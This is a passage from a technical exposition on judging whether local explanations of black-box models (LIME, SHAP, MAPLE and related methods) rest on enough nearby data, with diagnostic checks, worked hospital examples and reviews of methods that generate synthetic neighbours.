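with the intrinsic dimension $d^*$ in place of $d$. The method doesn't even have to know $d^*$. With 50 features and an intrinsic dimension of 3, the 50 nearest of 10,000 rows come from a region with a side of about 0.17 instead of 0.90.

How much this helps depends on the intrinsic dimension of ordinary tables. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) calculated the ratio of intrinsic dimension to number of features. It was at most 2% for four standard sets of images and between 39% and 81% for the four tables they list individually, though some other tables in their collection had ratios below 10%. Neighbouring pixels nearly repeat each other, whereas people usually design each column of a table to record something new.

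Mirkes and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of 25 databases with five methods. They found two of the methods unsuitable because adding copies of existing columns raised their estimates. The table below shows the range of estimates from the other three methods for six of the databases. The last two columns give the results of the cube formula for 50 neighbours, first using the number of features and then using the estimated dimensions. These results are only a rough guide because the formula assumes that the data are evenly spread.

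| Database | Rows | Features | Intrinsic dimension | Side from features | Side from intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC Gamma Telescope | 19,020 | 10 | 2.9 to 6 | 0.55 | 0.13 to 0.37 |
| Breast Cancer | 569 | 30 | 3.5 to 5 | 0.92 | 0.50 to 0.61 |
| Musk 2 | 6,598 | 166 | 4.1 to 7.8 | 0.97 | 0.30 to 0.53 |
| Climate Model Simulation Crashes | 540 | 18 | 17 to 22 | 0.88 | 0.87 to 0.90 |
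| Madelon | 2,600 | 500 | 14 to 436 | 0.99 | 0.75 to 0.99 |
| Gisette | 7,000 | 5,000 | 2 to 25 | 1.00 | 0.09 to 0.82 |

The reply works well for the telescope data, which have a low dimension and many rows. The breast cancer data have an equally low dimension, but with 569 rows the neighbourhood still spans at least half of the range. The reply does not help with the climate simulations, because their 18 features seem to be nearly independent. One estimate of their dimension exceeds the number of features, which is impossible and shows how rough these methods are. For Gisette, the neighbours could be very close or very far, depending on which estimate is right.

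Such disagreement is common. Bac and colleagues ran 19 estimators on 521 data sets, and the main pattern the estimators shared accounted for only 43% of the variation in their results. Kim and colleagues estimated that the telescope data have 5 or 7 dimensions, depending on the estimator, which would mean a side of up to 0.43. Nearest-neighbour estimators also tend to give values that are too low when the true dimension is high, as they did when Kim and colleagues tried them on 50 independent features. If they give an estimate of 20, the true dimension may be 20 or much higher. These estimators need close neighbours to measure the dimension correctly, so they are least reliable where neighbours are scarce.

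The apparent dimension of the data also depends on scale. Bac and colleagues explain that a neighbourhood has to be large compared with the noise in the measurements, yet small enough for the manifold to look flat. A slightly noisy curve looks like a line from far away, but at distances smaller than the noise it looks like a cloud that spreads in every direction. More data would therefore bring neighbours closer at first at the fast rate set by the low dimension, and then at the slow rate set by the full number of features. As a rule of thumb, Bac and colleagues expect trouble when the intrinsic dimension is far above the natural logarithm of the number of rows, which is 9.2 for 10,000 rows and only 13.8 for a million.

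The intrinsic dimension can also differ between regions of the same table. Kpotufe gives the example of data made up of several manifolds with different dimensions. Healthy patients might vary in a few predictable ways and seriously ill ones in many more, so a single estimate of dimension for the whole hospital could suggest that seriously ill patients have enough close neighbours when they don't.

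Even when the intrinsic dimension is low and correctly estimated, a linear surrogate gets only part of the benefit. Low dimension brings the neighbours closer because the features move together, but the separate effects of such features cannot be estimated from those neighbours. The breast cancer data have 30 features but only about four or five dimensions, so the rows near a target vary appreciably in only that many directions. They therefore determine only that many combinations of the 30 coefficients, and the regulariser determines the rest. A different penalty could change the coefficients a doctor reads without making the fit noticeably worse, whereas a doctor who looks at the nearest patients themselves does not need the coefficients and gets the full benefit of closer neighbours.

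## Judging whether an explanation rests on enough data

Some patients have fewer close neighbours than others, so a user has to check each explanation separately. The procedure below has five steps and starts with the one that takes the least work. The first three need only the neighbours' features and weights, so a user can do them before fitting a surrogate. No step has an agreed pass mark, and it is usually most useful to compare a row's values with those of other rows in the same table.

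### Five checks

Start with the distance to the $k$-th nearest row, where $k$ is the number of neighbours the explanation uses. Divide it by the median of the same distance over all rows of the table:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{r_k(x)}{\operatorname{median}_i\, r_k(x_i)}.$$

A ratio near 1 means the target's neighbours are about as close as a typical patient's. At a ratio of 3 they are three times as far away, and the slope error from curvature tends to be about three times as large. If every patient in the table is far from their neighbours, a target with a ratio of 1 is too, so it helps to convert the distance back into years of age and points of blood pressure.

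Next comes the effective number of neighbours,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With equal weights, the number of effective neighbours is the number of rows, and it falls towards 1 as one row comes to dominate. MAPLE gave patient A three neighbours with weights of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, which amount to 2.2 effective neighbours. A surrogate with an intercept and slopes for age and both pressures has four coefficients, so this neighbourhood can't determine them. A value below the number of coefficients is bad, and one below two or three times that number is doubtful. The formula treats every row as separate evidence, so ten visits by one patient count as ten neighbours.

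Even many neighbours are of little use if they hardly differ from one another. To measure their spread, subtract the neighbours' weighted average from each feature, divide by the feature's standard deviation in the whole table, and put the results in a matrix $Z$ with one row per neighbour. With the weights on the diagonal of $W$, each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $Z^\top W Z$ measures the squared spread along one direction. The condition number compares the widest direction with the narrowest:

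$$\kappa = \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}}.$$

If $\kappa$ is 20, a small irregularity in the model's outputs can shift the slope along the narrowest direction 20 times as far as the slope along the widest. If some feature never varies among the neighbours, $\kappa$ is infinite.

Because $\kappa$ is a ratio, a neighbourhood that is narrow in every direction can still pass. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) uses a formula that avoids this. The coefficients start with a prior variance of $\sigma^2$, and after the fit their covariance is $\sigma^2 (Z^\top W Z + I)^{-1}$. Along a direction where $Z^\top W Z$ has eigenvalue $\lambda$, the variance drops from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/(1+\lambda)$. An eigenvalue of 9 leaves 10% of the prior variance, while an eigenvalue of 0.1 leaves 91%, so the slope in that second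 direction comes mostly from the prior. The paper uses the formula to decide which invented input to try next, but it works equally well for real rows. The formula assumes a linear model plus random noise, so curvature affects it only if the surrogate visibly fits badly.

The fourth check is fidelity on neighbours outside the fit. With few rows, the usual way is to leave out one neighbour at a time, fit a surrogate $g_{-i}$ to the rest, and compare its output for the missing row with the model's:

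$$R^2_{\text{out}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\bigl(f(x_i) - g_{-i}(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i\,\bigl(f(x_i) - \bar f\,\bigr)^2}.$$

A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that predicts only as well as the neighbours' average output $\bar f$ scores 0. Negative scores are common when data are sparse. A score far below the ordinary $R^2$ means the surrogate is too flexible for the neighbours to constrain.

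In all 48 comparisons in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), the in-sample and out-of-sample errors differed by at most 0.005. Such close agreement is plausible with many points but can't be relied on with 20 real rows. The same paper warns that a surrogate can be accurate on average but wrong for inputs that share the target's values on the features in the explanation, which are the inputs the user takes the explanation to describe. The surrogate's error at the target is therefore worth checking separately, by subtracting its prediction from the black-box model's. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports that fidelity stops distinguishing good explanations from bad ones when the black-box model is severely overfitted, and recommends checking for overfitting first.

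Finally, resample the data. Draw rows from the table with replacement until the new table is as large as the old one, choose the neighbours again, refit the surrogate, and repeat this $B$ times, say 200. For each feature $j$, record how often the coefficient changes sign:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\operatorname{sign}\hat\beta_j^{(b)} \ne \operatorname{sign}\hat\beta_j\bigr].$$

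If the sign changes in more than about one resample in ten, the direction of the effect is too uncertain to interpret. Mase and colleagues' bootstrap of the COMPAS credits is a version of this check for averages. Each round needs to choose the neighbours again, because part of the uncertainty is about who the neighbours are. Resampling doesn't reveal an error that every resample shares. For example, if all of A's neighbours have lower blood pressure than A, every round gives a slope that is too low, and only the distance check gives a warning.

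### A surrogate that fits well and fails

All the numbers in this example are invented. For systolic pressures $P$ of 150 or more, a model gives a risk of $0.12 + (P-150)^2/2{,}500$ and ignores diastolic pressure $D$. The target, patient F, has average readings of 180 over 110 and a risk of 0.48. F's five nearest neighbours, with equal weights, are:

| Systolic | Diastolic | Model's output | Surrogate's output |
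|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 105.0 | 0.28 | 0.275 |
| 165 | 103.2 | 0.21 | 0.201 |
| 160 | 100.0 | 0.16 | 0.176 |
| 155 | 97.0 | 0.13 | 0.143 |
| 150 | 94.2 | 0.12 | 0.104 |

Ordinary least squares gives the surrogate

$$g = 0.18 + 0.027\,(P - 160) - 0.034\,(D - 99.9).$$

The fit is never off by more than 0.016 on these patients. A doctor who sees only the fit would conclude that higher diastolic pressure lowers F's risk. The distances are scaled by the standard deviations in the whole table, which are 20 for systolic and 10 for diastolic pressure. The median patient's fifth-nearest neighbour is 0.36 away.

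| Check | Result for patient F |
|---|---|
| Distance to the fifth neighbour | 2.18, or 6.1 times the median |
| Effective neighbours | 5, for three coefficients |
| Condition number | 24 |
| $R^2$ on the neighbours in the fit | 0.96 |
| $R^2$ with each neighbour left out in turn | −0.83 |
| Systolic coefficient when one neighbour is dropped | between −0.054 and +0.060 |
| Diastolic coefficient when one neighbour is dropped | between −0.096 and +0.100 |

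With only five rows, dropping one at a time is a simple substitute for the bootstrap. Dropping the first row, the patient most like F, does the most damage. The new surrogate fits the other four rows exactly, but its systolic slope of −0.054 and diastolic slope of +0.100 both have the opposite sign from before, and it gives the dropped patient a risk of 0.12 instead of 0.28.

As with the near-copies in the previous section, the fit uses small differences between the two pressures to approximate the curve. The eigenvalue in the narrowest direction is 0.002, so the five patients remove 0.2% of the prior variance there, by Chugh and colleagues' formula. The original systolic coefficient of 0.027 is close to the model's true slope of 0.024 at F only by chance. At F, the surrogate gives 0.37 and the model gives 0.48.

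BELLA's minimum of twice as many rows as features would have let this neighbourhood through, since it has two features and five rows.

### Repeating a run and resampling the data

Rerunning the least-squares fit on F's neighbours gives the same coefficients every time, because no step is random. Many papers measure stability by agreement between reruns, but any deterministic method passes this test, as DLIME did.

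Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, show that a stable explanation can still fit the model poorly. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between explanations from repeated runs with fresh random inputs, and fidelity as $R^2$ on invented inputs around the target. On California housing data, LIME with a linear surrogate scored 0.999 for stability but 0.297 for fidelity, meaning it accounted for less than a third of the variation in the model's outputs. A more flexible surrogate, a decision tree with smoothed splits, scored 0.973 for stability and 0.960 for fidelity. Using more invented inputs makes repeated runs agree more closely, but it adds no information about real houses.

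The rows that trained the black-box model are another source of uncertainty. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, calculate how far SHAP's credits could move if a few more rows with unknown outcomes had been in the training data. They keep every split of the trees fixed. If $n$ of the $N$ training rows in a leaf belong to the class of interest, the leaf's output is $n/N$, and $m$ extra rows could move it anywhere in

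$$\left[\frac{n}{N+m},\; \frac{n+m}{N+m}\right].$$

Adding two rows to a leaf with 30 cases out of 50 gives a case rate between 0.58 and 0.62, depending on how many of the new rows are cases. In a leaf with 3 cases out of 5, the range is 0.43 to 0.71, so leaves with few rows produce wide intervals. Each SHAP credit is a weighted sum of leaf outputs, so one can find the worst placement of the extra rows without retraining the model.

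A decision tree classed one patient as non-diabetic. Glucose had a credit of 0.137 in favour of that prediction (range 0.133 to 0.141), and body-mass index had 0.130 (range 0.122 to 0.135). These ranges overlap, so the tree's data don't show which of the two matters more, but both are well above the range for age, 0.053 to 0.073. A user can report glucose and body-mass index as the top two features without ranking them.

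To test the intervals, Zhu and colleagues retrained each model on 100 bootstrap samples and compared the interval widths with the range of credits across the retrained models. Across the features of one case, the rank correlations were 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees and 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests. A feature the model hardly uses has both a narrow interval and a narrow range of credits, which probably explains part of the agreement. The test doesn't show that wide intervals identify the patients with the least stable explanations, and a rank correlation can be high even if all the intervals are far too narrow.

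An explanation can also change with the kind of model used. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models that gave the same prediction, across 24 data sets. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP values was below 0.5. For one defendant whom both models rated high-risk, boosted trees put most weight on prior convictions and logistic regression on age. Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score based on such agreement. A low score is a good reason not to treat an explanation as a fact about defendants in general. But both explanations can be right about their own models, so agreement with another model doesn't help a defendant who wants to know what the court's model did.

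### Why explanations are hard to score

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a real black-box model, so researchers score explanations by how well they predict the model's outputs on other inputs. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) generates 50,000 synthetic samples within a fixed radius of the target and measures the surrogate's error on them. So many samples make the average error very precise, but the points may lie off the data manifold. Such a test also tends to favour surrogates trained on the same kind of points, which may have happened when Plumb and colleagues compared LIME with MAPLE.

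Using real rows avoids this problem, but data is then scarce again. *ExplainReduce* (2025) scores each local model by its average error on the target's five nearest neighbours, so the score depends heavily on each neighbour. For patient F, one neighbour accounts for four-fifths of the total leave-one-out squared error, and without it the surrogate would appear to fit reasonably well.

Those five rows are also the most important ones for fitting the surrogate. Holding them out for testing means fitting the surrogate to more distant patients, while using them for both fitting and testing makes the score too optimistic. Leaving out one row at a time is a compromise, but it scores several slightly different surrogates, none of which is the one the user sees. When the neighbours are far from the target, the test rows are too, so the score measures the surrogate's accuracy far from the target rather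 than at it.

A third option is to invent test inputs that stay close to real rows, which is what the frost study does.

### The frost study

*Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets* examines explanations for a rare class. Its neural network uses eight weather variables to predict whether frost occurs in a given Polish municipality on a given spring or summer day. The labels come from about 15 years of insurance policies and claims, and 1% of the cases are frosts. A network could be 99% accurate by never predicting frost, so the researchers trained theirs with focal loss, which gives more weight to difficult cases and can also give more weight to the rare class.

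On the test set, with about 30,000 frost-free cases and 300 frosts, the network had an F1 score of 1.00 for the common class and 0.51 for frost. An F1 score of 0.51 means nearly two errors, counting both missed frosts and false alarms, for every frost the network correctly predicted. All days from one municipality went into the same part of the data, but a cold night usually covers many municipalities, so the 300 frosts probably represent far fewer independent events.

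The perturbations follow medoids, the central rows of the validation clusters described earlier. For a target $x$, the study finds the matching cluster, takes the five medoids nearest to that cluster's own, and picks one of them, $x^M$, at random. It then moves each feature of the target a short way towards the medoid:

$$\tilde x_j = (1-\bar\lambda)\,x_j + \bar\lambda\, x^M_j, \qquad \bar\lambda \sim \text{Beta}\bigl(100\lambda,\; 100(1-\lambda)\bigr).$$

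With the study's $\lambda = 0.05$, the average step covers 5% of the distance. The study makes 100 such points per target before filtering them by predicted class. Each point is invented but lies near a real case, in the direction of another.

The reliability measure compares the explanation $e(x)$ with the explanations of these points, using the Spearman correlation $\rho$ between the two rankings of the features:

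$$\hat R(x) = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{\tilde x \in N} \rho\bigl(e(x), e(\tilde x)\bigr), \qquad \hat C(x) = \rho\bigl(e(x), \bar e(x)\bigr).$$

$\hat R$ is the robustness score. In the consistency score $\hat C$, $\bar e(x)$ is the average of the neighbours' explanations, with more weight on closer points. The study applied both to three methods that trace a network's output back through its layers, and to an ensemble that merges the three. These are the averages for frost cases, with standard deviations in brackets:

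| Method | Robustness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 89.3% (8.4) | 97.6% (3.6) |
| DeepLIFT | 97.7% (2.3) | 99.4% (1.5) |
| Layerwise Relevance Propagation | 76.8% (15.7) | 89.9% (20.0) |
| Ensemble | 79.0% (12.6) | 89.2% (13.7) |

The study also tested neighbourhoods made with random noise. These shifted robustness for both classes, but more for frost. This is evidence that off-manifold inputs distort scores most for rare cases, which have the fewest real rows for comparison.

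The high scores in the table are weaker evidence. A 5% step is small, and a smooth network's explanation changes little over a short distance whether or not any training data lie nearby. As the paper notes, consistency is almost automatically high when the neighbours' explanations resemble the original. Neither score involves resampling the roughly 2,500 frosts in the training data, so a network trained on a different set of frosts could give a quite different explanation despite DeepLIFT's 97.7%. The network being explained is also wrong about frost more often than it is right. The researchers call their results preliminary and plan to vary the network's accuracy and the degree of imbalance.

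### Withholding an explanation

The robustness score comes from Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, who also turn it into a rule for flagging explanations. They compute the score for the target and predict it a second time from the scores of nearby validation rows, typically seven. If both values are at least 0.80, the explanation counts as robust. If only the target's own score is high enough, the explanation is uncertain, because the target lies in a region where explanations tend to be unstable. If the target's own score is too low, the explanation is not robust. These are the results for five of their eight data sets:

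| Data set | Robust | Uncertain | Not robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean | 79.1% | 5.6% | 15.3% |
| Adult (incomes) | 63.4% | 7.1% | 29.5% |
| HELOC (credit) | 62.8% | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| White wine | 7.5% | 26.5% | 66.0% |
| Mushroom | 0.0% | 1.2% | 98.8% |

The networks classified every mushroom in the training data correctly, yet almost no explanation passed. Vascotto and colleagues attribute this to using one threshold for all the data sets. How several methods are merged into one explanation matters just as much. On a cancer data set, 62% of explanations were robust with their ranking-based ensemble and 100% with a plain average.

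They had no correct answer to compare with, so they tested the rule by training three networks of similar accuracy on each data set, expecting the networks to disagree more often about cases with unstable explanations. On HELOC, the networks disagreed on 44% of the non-robust cases and 18% of the robust ones. On a data set of beans, the figures were 4.4% and 4.7%. They also scored how well robustness separates agreement from disagreement, with 0.5 being chance. The scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.73 on the seven data sets where they could compute them. Even a high score would show mainly that the rule finds uncertain predictions, which need not have bad explanations.

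*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* bases its rule directly on a lack of data. For a random forest, it takes the entropy of the trees' average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual trees:

$$\text{EU}(x) = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k(x)\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H\bigl(p_k(x)\bigr).$$

If every tree gives a probability of 50%, the epistemic uncertainty is 0, because the trees all give the same prediction, even though it favours neither class. If half the trees give 0% and the other half 100%, it is 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. When epistemic uncertainty is high, the rule is to withhold the explanation and tell the user that the model lacks training data for the case. Otherwise, the user is shown a counterfactual in regions where the classes overlap, and feature scores in regions where they are well separated.

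In a data set of glass samples, the paper examines the test case with the highest uncertainty. SHAP ranks barium content and refractive index as its most important features, and a plot of the two shows the case lying apart from the training data. The example is persuasive, but the paper doesn't test whether the explanations it withholds are generally worse than those it shows. The entropy formula can also miss isolated cases, because far from the data every tree returns the value of an outermost leaf, and those values may agree. The paper's alternative measure, which uses the target's nearest neighbours, rises directly as the data thin out.

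*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) presents REX, a method that trains a classifier on examples of good and bad explanations to score the quality of each explanation. If the score falls below a threshold, REX withholds both the explanation and the prediction, and a person decides the case. The threshold can be set according to how many cases people have time to handle, or so that the share of cases rejected equals the share of bad explanations in the training examples.

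Stradiotti and colleagues compared REX with a simple rule that rejects cases far from their nearest training rows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the distance rule scored 0.61 on breast cancer data (REX scored 0.67), 0.54 on sleep recordings (REX 0.77) and 0.63 on incomes (REX 0.94). These results are weak evidence against using distance as a warning sign, because the black-box models tested were linear, and there is no particular reason for explanations of linear models to get worse far from the data. The comparison also favours REX because the quality labels were derived partly from measures of faithfulness and stability that REX receives as inputs.

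They also collected real judgements from people who know football. These people rated explanations of a model that predicts whether a shot will score, with five ratings for each of 1,050 shots. REX scored 0.64 at predicting which explanations people would reject. The distance rule scored 0.39, so people tended to rate explanations for unusual shots slightly higher.

These ratings measure whether an explanation matches what people expect, not whether enough data support it. In some benchmark tests, an explanation counted as bad if it gave weight to a feature that should be irrelevant for reasons of fairness. Withholding such an explanation is defensible in REX because a person takes over the decision. But a system that kept the prediction and withheld only the explanation would hide the evidence that its model was biased.

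## What to do where neighbours are too few

When the checks show that patient F has too few neighbours, the hospital can withhold the explanation. Usually it can instead find more real patients, accept a coarser explanation, or invent patients who differ only slightly from real ones.

### Adding real rows

Björklund and colleagues pointed out that a surrogate's rows need no known outcomes. The hospital can therefore often add many more rows. It may have followed 10,000 patients for years to record their strokes, but measured the blood pressure of 200,000 patients. All 200,000 can serve as neighbours once the model has made a prediction for each.

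With twenty times as many rows, the neighbours are about 2.7 times closer if the data have an intrinsic dimension of three, but only 1.35 times closer if the dimension is ten.

Choosing which rows to add helps more than adding them at random. Suppose one patient in 500 has a systolic pressure above 175. A thousand random records would add about two such patients, while a search of the archive for high pressures could turn up hundreds. This uneven selection does little harm to a surrogate fitted near F, but it distorts cohort Shapley because the extra high-pressure patients raise the overall average it compares the target with. Reducing the weight of high-pressure patients to match their share of all patients corrects this.

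Extra rows don't make up for missing training data. If the training data included hardly any patients like F, the model's predictions for them are extrapolations, and adding a hundred such patients to the surrogate's fit only helps it reproduce those extrapolations accurately. The explanation could then pass every check even though little training data supports the prediction. The hospital should therefore report F's distance to the nearest training rows separately from F's distance to the rows used to fit the surrogate.

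### Giving up detail or locality

F's five neighbours could not separate the effects of the two blood pressures. If the hospital drops diastolic pressure from the surrogate and refits it to the same five patients, it gets

$$g = 0.18 + 0.008\,(P - 160).$$

| | Both pressures | Systolic only |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ on the neighbours in the fit | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| $R^2$ with each neighbour left out in turn | −0.83 | 0.65 |
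| Systolic coefficient when one neighbour is dropped | −0.054 to +0.060 | 0.006 to 0.010 |
| Surrogate's output for F (the model gives 0.48) | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The simpler surrogate, which omits diastolic pressure, fits slightly worse but is far more stable. However, its systolic coefficient also includes any contribution from diastolic pressure. In F's case that contribution is zero, because the model ignores diastolic pressure. In patient A's surrogate, the slopes were 0.005 for systolic and 0.001 for diastolic pressure. If diastolic pressure rises by 0.7 points for each systolic point among the neighbours, a surrogate without it would give systolic pressure a slope of $0.005 + 0.7 \times 0.001 = 0.0057$. "Blood pressure" would be a more accurate label for that coefficient.

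Dropping a feature doesn't bring the neighbours closer. The new slope of 0.008 is right for a patient at 160, where the neighbours are centred, but the model's slope at F's pressure of 180 is 0.024. Widening the neighbourhood would make this mismatch worse if the only patients left to add have lower pressures. The hospital can still use the result if it states the range, saying that among patients with systolic pressures from 150 to 170, ten more points go with about 0.08 more risk. This doesn't show how the model treats someone at 180.

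A feature can also be dropped from the distance calculation but kept in the surrogate. If all of A's nearest neighbours are non-smokers, ignoring smoking in the search brings in smokers who are similar in the other features, such as age and blood pressure, so the surrogate can estimate the effect of smoking. This works only if the data contain such smokers, and the estimate is an average if the effect varies among the neighbours.

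### Real rows with a little noise

If the hospital can neither find more patients nor accept less detail, it has to create synthetic patients. *MeLIME* (Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues, 2020) generates new inputs from the real rows within a radius $r$ of the target. Its simplest generator picks one of these rows at random, adds a small amount of normally distributed noise, and repeats. The generated points follow the data instead of spreading out in all directions.

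A test of MeLIME used 10,000 points along a noisy spiral and a neural network that predicts the spiral's length up to each point. At the target $(0, 8)$, the curve runs almost horizontally, so the length depends mainly on $x_1$. LIME gave high importance to $x_2$ because it had sampled the empty space between the turns. MeLIME gave high importance to $x_1$, with the correct sign.

However, ten thousand points in two dimensions are plentiful. If the radius contains only one real row, every new point is that row plus noise, and the method becomes ordinary random perturbation. Botari and colleagues also warn that the generator can be ineffective with many features, and they offer versions that first compress the rows into fewer dimensions.

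The tutorial SymTorch's *SupraLocal Interpretable Model Agnostic Explanations (SLIME)* describes a method that keeps real and invented points separate in the loss. SymTorch is a software library that approximates neural networks with formulas, and its surrogate can be any short formula, not only a linear one. It searches for the formula $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z \in S} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2 \;+\; M \sum_{z \in N} \bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2,$$

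where $N$ holds the nearest real rows, $S$ holds synthetic points drawn from a normal distribution around the target, and $M$ sets the weight of the real rows. By default $N$ has ten rows, $S$ is empty and $M$ is 1. Ten rows are very few for a search over arbitrary formulas, so a user with sparse data has a strong incentive to add synthetic points. Their spread depends on the spread of the real neighbours, so the cloud is widest where the data are thinnest.

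In the tutorial's example, a network separates two interleaved spirals with 99.75% accuracy, and the formula is fitted to 50 real rows and 10,000 synthetic points. With $M = 1$, the real rows have almost no influence. Giving them as much influence as the synthetic points could require an $M$ of up to 200. SymTorch then compares the formula with the network on synthetic points, and the two match well. But a constant output of 0.9994 had a mean squared error of only 0.0006, so nearly all the weight lay on points from one class. Agreement on such points is weak evidence that the formula puts the boundary in the right place.

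### LUX: inventing points only near the boundary

Bobek and Nalepa (2023), in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, examined how invented points affect rule-based explanations. Two earlier methods, LORE and EXPLAN, fit a decision tree to invented points around the target and read a rule off the target's branch, such as "if systolic pressure is above 160 and age is above 55, risk is high". Bobek and Nalepa found that many branches of these trees were "phantom branches", which contain invented points but no real rows. The share of phantom branches grew with the number of features. A patient who followed a counterfactual taken from one would be aiming for a combination of values that no one in the data has.

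LUX builds its tree mostly from real rows. For each class that the black-box model predicts, it first takes the rows nearest to the target. It then adds rows of the target's own class that lie close to the chosen rows of the other classes, so that both sides of the boundary are well represented. Next, a clustering algorithm finds the dense regions of the whole table, and LUX adds every cluster that overlaps the rows chosen so far.

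Only after this does LUX invent points, and it derives them from rows for which the model's confidence is more than one standard deviation below its average. It shifts copies of these rows by a small step,

$$x'_j = x_j - \alpha\,\frac{d\phi_j}{dx_j},$$

where $\phi_j$ is the SHAP credit of feature $j$ and $\alpha$ sets the step size. LUX estimates the derivative by regressing the credits on the feature's values. The step lowers the credits, which should move the copy towards the boundary. SHAP also guides the tree, because LUX multiplies the usual score of each candidate split by the feature's average SHAP importance.

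Bobek and Nalepa compared LUX with LORE, EXPLAN and Anchor, another rule-based method, on 57 real data sets. They measured fidelity by the F1 score and reported average ranks, with 4 as the best. LUX averaged 3.40, LORE 2.54, EXPLAN 2.47 and Anchor 1.58. LUX always ranked first in the comparison of phantom branches, which left out Anchor. Its rules covered no more cases than Anchor's. The ranks don't show how large any of the differences were.

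LUX can still use impossible inputs, because standard SHAP computes its credits from mixed rows. It also helps little when the target is isolated. By default it sets no limit on distance, so it takes the nearest rows of each class however far away they are, along with any clusters they belong to. The tree then describes real patients who aren't close to F. Bobek and Nalepa add that relying on distance could be a problem when there are many features, and that the method needs a lot of time and memory on large data sets.

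### EMaP: stepping off the manifold at a right angle

LUX and MeLIME try to keep invented points among the real ones. In *EMaP*, Vu, Mai and Thai (2025) argue that such points can leave the explanation undetermined. They draw two classes of points along a single line in a plane. Any boundary that crosses the line at the right place separates the classes perfectly, so adding more points on the line doesn't help determine which way the model's boundary runs. This is the earlier problem of neighbours that don't vary in some direction.

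EMaP therefore removes the part of the noise that runs along the manifold:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon - P_x\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $P_x\,\varepsilon$ is its projection onto a flat approximation of the manifold at $x$. Subtracting the projection from the noise leaves a step at a right angle to the data. Vu and colleagues justify this step on the grounds that it changes the distances between rows very little. If two rows are 1 apart and each moves by 0.1 along the line that joins them, the distance can change by 0.2. If they move at right angles to that line, it changes by at most $\sqrt{1 + 0.2^2} - 1$, or about 0.02.

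To find the manifold, EMaP first maps the data to two or three dimensions with an algorithm called UMAP. It picks the target and several rows from each class as starting points, estimates the flat approximation at each, and creates its perturbations there. LIME then fits its surrogate to these points, weighted by their distance from the target on the map.

For patient A, a step along the manifold moves both blood pressures in the same direction, and a step at right angles to it raises one while lowering the other. EMaP is therefore designed to leave the manifold, but only slightly. In the two-line picture, short steps from a target would give the same explanation for both models unless a boundary passed very close to the data.

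Vu and colleagues tested EMaP on four sets of product reviews with a logistic regression, whose non-zero coefficients show which words matter. LIME recovered these words more accurately with EMaP's points than with its own. On two image data sets, EMaP had lower infidelity than the other black-box methods, but this score is also computed from altered images. The inputs ran from 0 to 1, and the noise had a radius of 0.001 for text and 0.0001 for images. Such small steps suit the smooth models in these tests, but they would hardly ever change the output of a random forest, which changes only at thresholds. The surrogate would then learn little beyond the differences between the starting points, which are real rows.

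The extra computation is modest. A one-time mapping of 60,000 images took about four minutes, and each explanation then took 1.3 to 1.5 seconds instead of 0.7 to 0.8.

### POMELO: a generative model makes the variations

Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026), in *POMELO*, replace LIME's greyed-out patches with complete new images from a generative model. One version uses a normalizing flow, a network that converts an image into a list of numbers $z$ and can convert any such list back into an image. POMELO mixes the target's list with a random one,

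$$\tilde{z} = (1-\lambda)\,z + \lambda\,z^{*},$$

and turns the result into a new face. The mixing factor $\lambda$ averages 0.5, so a typical variation is halfway between the target and a random face. A second version adds noise to the image and has a diffusion model remove it again with some randomness. Because the whole image changes, POMELO records how much each segment has changed and fits the linear surrogate to those amounts.

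The tests used portraits of celebrities and a network that classifies hair colour. Ademi and colleagues scored how far the variations were from the training images, with lower scores meaning closer:

| Images | Score |
|---|---|
| Variations from the flow | 398 |
| Real portraits not used in training | 413 |
| Variations from the diffusion model | 415 |
| Blurred segments | 496 |
| Grey segments | 611 |
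| Unrelated photographs | 640 |
| Black segments | 717 |

By this measure, a portrait with blacked-out segments is less like the training data than a photograph of something other than a face. The flow's variations score slightly lower than real portraits, which suggests they are a little more typical.

The flow's explanations also overlapped more with human outlines of the hair than ordinary LIME's did, partly because the flow follows the data. Ademi and colleagues explain that if every blond celebrity had blue eyes, the generator would change hair and eyes together, and the explanation would highlight both, even if the classifier didn't use the eyes. For the same reason, Cohort Shapley gives credit to features the model doesn't use.

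Ademi and colleagues measured fidelity by replacing pixels in order of importance and recording how the prediction changed. Each kind of explanation did best when the test replaced pixels in the same way as the images used to build it, for example by blurring them or blacking them out. They were therefore hesitant to draw definite conclusions from the results.

Generating 1,000 variations took about 5 seconds with the flow model and 35 with the diffusion model, compared with 2 for LIME's usual patches. The data requirement is a bigger obstacle for a hospital, because POMELO needs the training data of the model being explained, or similar data, and enough of it to train a generator.

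### Estimating a manifold from too few rows

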